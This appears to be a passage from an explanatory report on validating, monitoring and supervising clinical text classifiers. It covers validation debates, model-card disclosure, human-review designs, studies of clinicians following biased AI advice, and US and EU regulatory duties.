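Neither list has a pass mark, so a paper can report every item and still describe a poor classifier. Collins and colleagues say that their list does not prescribe how to evaluate a model and is not a tool for appraising quality.

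*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for appraising models, written for hospitals and companies as well as researchers. It has 16 questions about how a model was developed and 18 about how it was evaluated, covering participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Users judge risk of bias and applicability separately. Risk of bias is the chance that the reported performance is systematically wrong for the study's target population. Applicability is whether the study is relevant to the assessor's own patients and purpose. A well-conducted study of intensive-care notes from Boston would have a low risk of bias but could still be of little use to a rural clinic.

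### Local tests or tests everywhere

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that a classifier has worked at other hospitals. Futoma and colleagues think the demand for models that work everywhere does harm. They imagine a model that helps hospital A prevent outbreaks of a contagious infection but fails at hospital B, because it learned patterns that depend on an antibiotic policy hospital B doesn't have. They don't think this failure is a reason for hospital A to stop using it. They add that trying to build universal models often produces systems that are mediocre at many sites instead of good at one.

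Youssef and colleagues go further and would replace external validation with local validation, done before every deployment and regularly afterwards. They are suspicious of any model that depends on how a hospital operates but performs equally well everywhere. For example, a readmission model that worked the same in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai would have to be insensitive to enormous differences in patients and care.

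Van Calster and colleagues agree that no model is ever finally validated, but they conclude that models need testing at more sites. In one of their examples, researchers tested a model that predicts death from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The pooled AUC was 0.77, but the AUC at a new site could be between 0.63 and 0.87. The number of deaths at a new site could be between 0.23 and 1.89 times the number predicted. Knowing these ranges helps a hospital judge the risk before it buys the model. *From bedside to bench* likewise calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place that developed it, while accepting that it must be repeated. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) also argue for more external validation because they are concerned that results in medical machine learning do not reproduce elsewhere.

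The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because both want a hospital to test a classifier that someone else built, and that local test is an external validation. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local study before use, and Futoma and colleagues concede that only data from several centres can show whether a model works at a new one. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap* sensibly proposes choosing tests according to how widely the classifier is meant to be used. Local tests over time can be the main evidence for a hospital that builds a classifier for itself, but not for a company that sells one to 200 hospitals.

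Local tests are not enough for small groups of patients, although Youssef and colleagues write that local validation can assess fairness robustly. The example hospital needed ten months of notes to test a group that made up a tenth of its patients, and it could never test one that made up 1%. Youssef and colleagues also favour regular retraining, which adds to the work because Amir's results imply that each new version needs its own group tests. Pooling notes from many hospitals would supply enough patients, but Schrouff's team found that a gap measured across many sites may be larger, smaller or reversed at any one of them. A small hospital therefore depends on other hospitals' results for its smallest groups, and if there are none, it has good reason to have a person read those patients' notes.

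## What human supervision can and cannot catch

Having a person read the notes is the usual safeguard where testing is inadequate, and developers who publish medical classifiers often require it. How much it protects patients depends on which notes the person reads and whether they have already seen the classifier's answer.

### What model cards disclose

Hugging Face is a public site for sharing models. Each model has a model card, where the developer can describe the training data, test results and suitable uses. Anyone can download Bio_ClinicalBERT there, fine-tune it and publish the result. Khairo23's *symptoms-biobert*, for example, sorts descriptions of symptoms into 264 diseases, and its card restricts it to education and research.

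Other cards contain much less. The one for tarasophia's *Bio_ClinicalBERT_medical* is empty. On the cards for *clinical_bert_ft*, *biobert_model* and *Bio_ClinicalBERT-medical-text-classification*, the sections on intended uses and training data contain only the words "More information needed". *Bio_ClinicalBERT-medical-text-classification* has an accuracy of 27.3% on an "unknown dataset". That would be worse than guessing with two equally common labels and quite good with 100, but the card doesn't give the number of labels.

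The training log can reveal a problem even when the model card is nearly blank. After one pass through the training texts (apparently about 2,700), *biobert_model* had an accuracy of 69.0% and an average loss of 0.65. In the finished model, accuracy had risen to 87.1%, but loss had also risen, to 0.96. The loss is normally the average of the −log p penalty used in fine-tuning, so it should fall as the answers improve. It most likely rose because the model had come to assign extremely high probabilities to its remaining wrong answers. If the model typically gave its right answers a probability of 90%, it gave the correct label only about 0.1% on a typical text that it got wrong. A reviewer who checked only the model's uncertain answers would probably miss most of those errors.

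The more useful model cards describe the data or the failures. *MAUDE Adverse Event Severity Classifier* was trained on 154,776 reports of problems with medical devices, about 8% of which involved a death. Its developers gave rare categories more weight in training, which helps the classifier find deaths but inflates its probabilities for them. If there were only two labels and the weighting fully offset the rarity of deaths, a predicted probability of 50% would mean about an 8% chance that the report involved a death.

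The model card for *Clamifision v1*, which decides whether a text is about medicine, warns against relying on it alone in high-stakes uses without human review. It also reports that an earlier version, trained only on formal sources, confidently classified "my chest hurts, should I worry?" as non-medical. Staff who know this can check messages written by patients, but they wouldn't know where to look if they were only told to supervise the model. Detailed documentation doesn't make a model ready for use in care. *Model & Data Card* (vadimbelsky, 2026) reports tests of an emergency triage classifier on 9,318 records from four collections, but still limits it to research.

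### Four ways to involve a person

The hospital in the adverse drug reaction example runs its classifier on about 1,800 summaries a month. At the rates measured in testing, 126 would describe a reaction, and the classifier would flag 109 of these, miss 17, and raise about 84 false alarms. The table shows what a person could catch under four arrangements if reviewing each summary takes three minutes.

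| What a person checks | Summaries read | Hours a month | False alarms caught (of 84) | Missed reactions caught (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every summary | 1,800 | 90 | up to 84 | up to 17 |
| Flagged summaries only | 193 | 10 | up to 84 | 0 |
| A random 100, at the end of the month | 100 | 5 | about 5, late | about 1, late |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pharmacists who check only the summaries the classifier flags keep false alarms out of the allergy record with modest effort. But they cannot catch a reaction the classifier misses, however careful they are, because they never see that summary. They also cannot judge from the flagged summaries how many reactions the classifier misses.

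Reviewing only flagged patients can also hide a gap between patient groups. In the invented heart disease example, the classifier's flags were equally reliable for men and women, so a doctor who checked only those flags would not have noticed that it missed a larger share of women with the disease than of men with it.

Reading every summary can catch both kinds of error, but it takes more than half of one person's working month, and the classifier then saves no reading. It also requires unusual concentration, because only about one in 95 unflagged summaries contains a missed reaction, so the reader would find one roughly every five hours. A faster compromise is to read only the flagged summaries and those the classifier is least certain about, but this leaves unread the summaries where it confidently missed a reaction.

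A retrospective audit usually comes too late to help the patients whose summaries it covers. It is meant to estimate how often the classifier fails, but 100 summaries a month is a small sample for that. If the classifier missed 17 reactions every month, the sample would include none of them in 38% of months.

Skipping human review is easier to defend when the correct answer becomes known without anyone reading the notes. For example, a hospital can compare every predicted length of stay with the actual discharge date. It has no such check for drug reactions, and even someone who reads the notes can't find a reaction that the doctor never wrote down.

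### How reviewers respond to wrong advice

These figures hold only if reviewers notice every error they are shown, and experiments suggest that they often don't. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. Predictions from a standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

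Some clinicians also received explanations that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction. With the biased model, these clinicians' accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without AI. This was about two points better than without explanations, but the difference could have been due to chance, so the explanations did little to help clinicians recognise bad advice.

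A study of brain scans also found little benefit from explanations, according to the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 scans under three conditions. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a map of the image areas behind the prediction raised this to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain. The conditions came one after another, so some of the improvement with the AI prediction may have come from a second look at the scans.

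The wording of the software's advice may matter more. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts for an online experiment. Each participant read eight invented calls to a crisis hotline, all about men in mental health emergencies, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent, and randomly varied his race and religion.

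Some participants decided without AI. The others saw advice from a version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, that was either unbiased or biased towards calling the police for Black and Muslim men. Fine-tuning on 2,000 short sentences was enough to create the bias. The advice was either an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", or a flag that the call carried a risk of violence.

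The table gives odds ratios for calling the police, where 1 means no difference between the groups. At an odds ratio of 1.54, a participant who called the police for 30% of white men would call them for about 40% of Black men. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

| Advice | Clinicians, Black men compared with white men | Clinicians, Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion | Non-experts, Black men compared with white men | Non-experts, Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion |
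|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased, as an instruction | 1.54* | 1.49* | 1.55* | 1.72* |
| Biased, as a flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Biased instructions made both clinicians and non-experts treat the groups differently, so clinical experience offered no clear protection. With flags, the differences disappeared or became too small to detect. The evidence that flags help is stronger for Muslim men than for Black men. Judging by the confidence intervals, the drop from 1.54 to 1.12 among clinicians could be due to chance.

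Flags also reduced the influence of good advice. When the unbiased model recommended the police, the clinicians' odds of calling them were 2.74 times as high with an instruction and 1.57 times as high with a flag. A hospital that uses flags gives up some of the benefit of a good classifier to limit the harm from a bad one. Adam and colleagues caution that stating race and religion openly may have made participants more careful to avoid bias, so the apparent fairness of the group without AI may not hold in practice.

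The drug reaction classifier is probably safer if it displays "possible reaction, see page 3" rather than "add penicillin allergy". Anyone auditing the classifier should record their own answer before seeing its output, because otherwise the audit will partly measure how much the output sways them.

### Monitoring after launch

Software can track a classifier's inputs and outputs every day at almost no cost. Useful input measures include the number of notes, their length and type, and their section headings. Useful output measures include the share of notes flagged and the average probability, broken down by ward and patient group. Sudden changes in these figures can reveal a new template or a broken data feed, but the figures do not measure whether the classifier's answers are right.

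Suppose doctors at the example hospital start describing reactions in new words, and recall falls from 87% to 60%. The classifier now misses 50 reactions a month instead of 17. It flags about 160 summaries, or 8.9% of the total. The hospital planned to switch it off if that share fell below 8.6%, so the fall in recall would not trigger the shutoff.

To catch this fall in recall, someone has to label a sample of the unflagged summaries. In a random sample of 300, which takes 15 hours to read, the hospital should expect about three missed reactions at the old recall and nine at the new one. If it investigates whenever it finds seven or more, it has about an 80% chance of noticing the fall in the first month. It would also investigate needlessly in about 4% of normal months.

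Small groups are much harder to monitor this way. For a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, the hospital would need to read all of the group's unflagged summaries for three months, about 480 summaries and 24 hours of work, to have a similar or better chance of noticing the same fall. Reading every summary for the group, flagged or not, would take only three more hours and could protect those patients immediately, so relying on automated alerts is worse than having someone read the summaries for such a group.

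The person responsible for switching off the classifier should not have to wait for a committee, and a deputy should cover absences. The hospital also needs to be able to do the work by hand. In the example, switching off the classifier adds 90 hours of reading a month, and a hospital that has cut those hours from its staffing will be tempted to leave a faulty classifier running. The software should also store each output with the classifier's version number, so that staff can find and correct the labels produced before anyone noticed the fault.

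### US discrimination law

The main US rule on biased classifiers is section 92.210 of the regulations under Section 1557, the anti-discrimination provision of the Affordable Care Act. The rule, set out in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), applies to hospitals and other health programmes that receive money from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers any tool used to support clinical decisions. Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those traits and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

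It is unclear how the duty to identify tools applies to text. A classifier that reads free text has no separate field for race, but a note that opens with "54-year-old Black woman" arguably supplies that input. A model can often infer race even from a note that has it redacted. The general prohibition applies to clinical tools with or without such an input. The law firm McDermott says in *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* that the definition excludes tools unrelated to clinical decisions, such as those for scheduling and automated medical coding.

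The rule doesn't require human review. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) lists review by a qualified professional as one of several possible ways to reduce risk, along with staff training, audits in real use and a register of risky tools. The office expects more of a large hospital than of a small practice. It also suggests testing whether a tool's output changes with a patient's recorded race or sex. The example hospital's classifier passed such a counterfactual test despite its recall gap for patients who needed an interpreter.

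A June notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that a court had struck down the parts of the Section 1557 rule that defined sex discrimination to include gender identity. Section 92.210 remains in force, but HHS is now unlikely to act against a classifier that works badly only for transgender patients.

In July, HHS also ended liability for unintended racial disparities under Title VI, a civil rights law that covers race, colour and national origin. Its investigators can still use statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* stresses that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination and its enforcement methods from that law, so HHS might become less willing to pursue unintended gaps under section 92.210. Most of the gaps researchers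 have found in text classifiers are unintended.

### Less disclosure from vendors

A third change makes it harder for hospitals to learn what they are buying. Since January 2025, certified health record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about that tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include the training data, the intended patients, the known risks and how the developer tested it. The requirement never covered the models that individuals share on Hugging Face, but it gave hospitals a right to information from many commercial vendors.

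The federal health IT office, ONC, has dropped this model card requirement (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). ONC's rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was published on 28 October and takes effect on 27 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. Hospitals still have to make reasonable efforts to find risky tools, and the Office for Civil Rights recommends asking vendors about inputs. A hospital that wants reliable answers should put the 31 items in its purchase contract.

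### The FDA and the EU

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs a 2016 US law excludes from the definition of a medical device, and so from regulation as one. One condition, quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. A classifier that acts on its own labels without a professional's review cannot meet that condition. If its purpose is diagnosis or treatment, the FDA may well regard it as a device.

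It is hard to see what a reviewer could examine as "the basis" of a fine-tuned encoder's probability, other than the note itself. Pointing to the sentence that mentions a rash would help a pharmacist confirm a flag, but a "no reaction" result has no equivalent sentence to point to.

The January 2026 guidance is slightly more lenient than the 2022 version. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will generally not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The rules for prompted models may change too. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in patient care in August.

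The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include emergency triage systems and AI medical devices that need outside assessment. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If staff review only flagged summaries, the hospital would also need audits to make this oversight effective.

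As adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to start in August 2026 for triage systems and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. European hospitals should confirm the date for their type of system before signing a contract.
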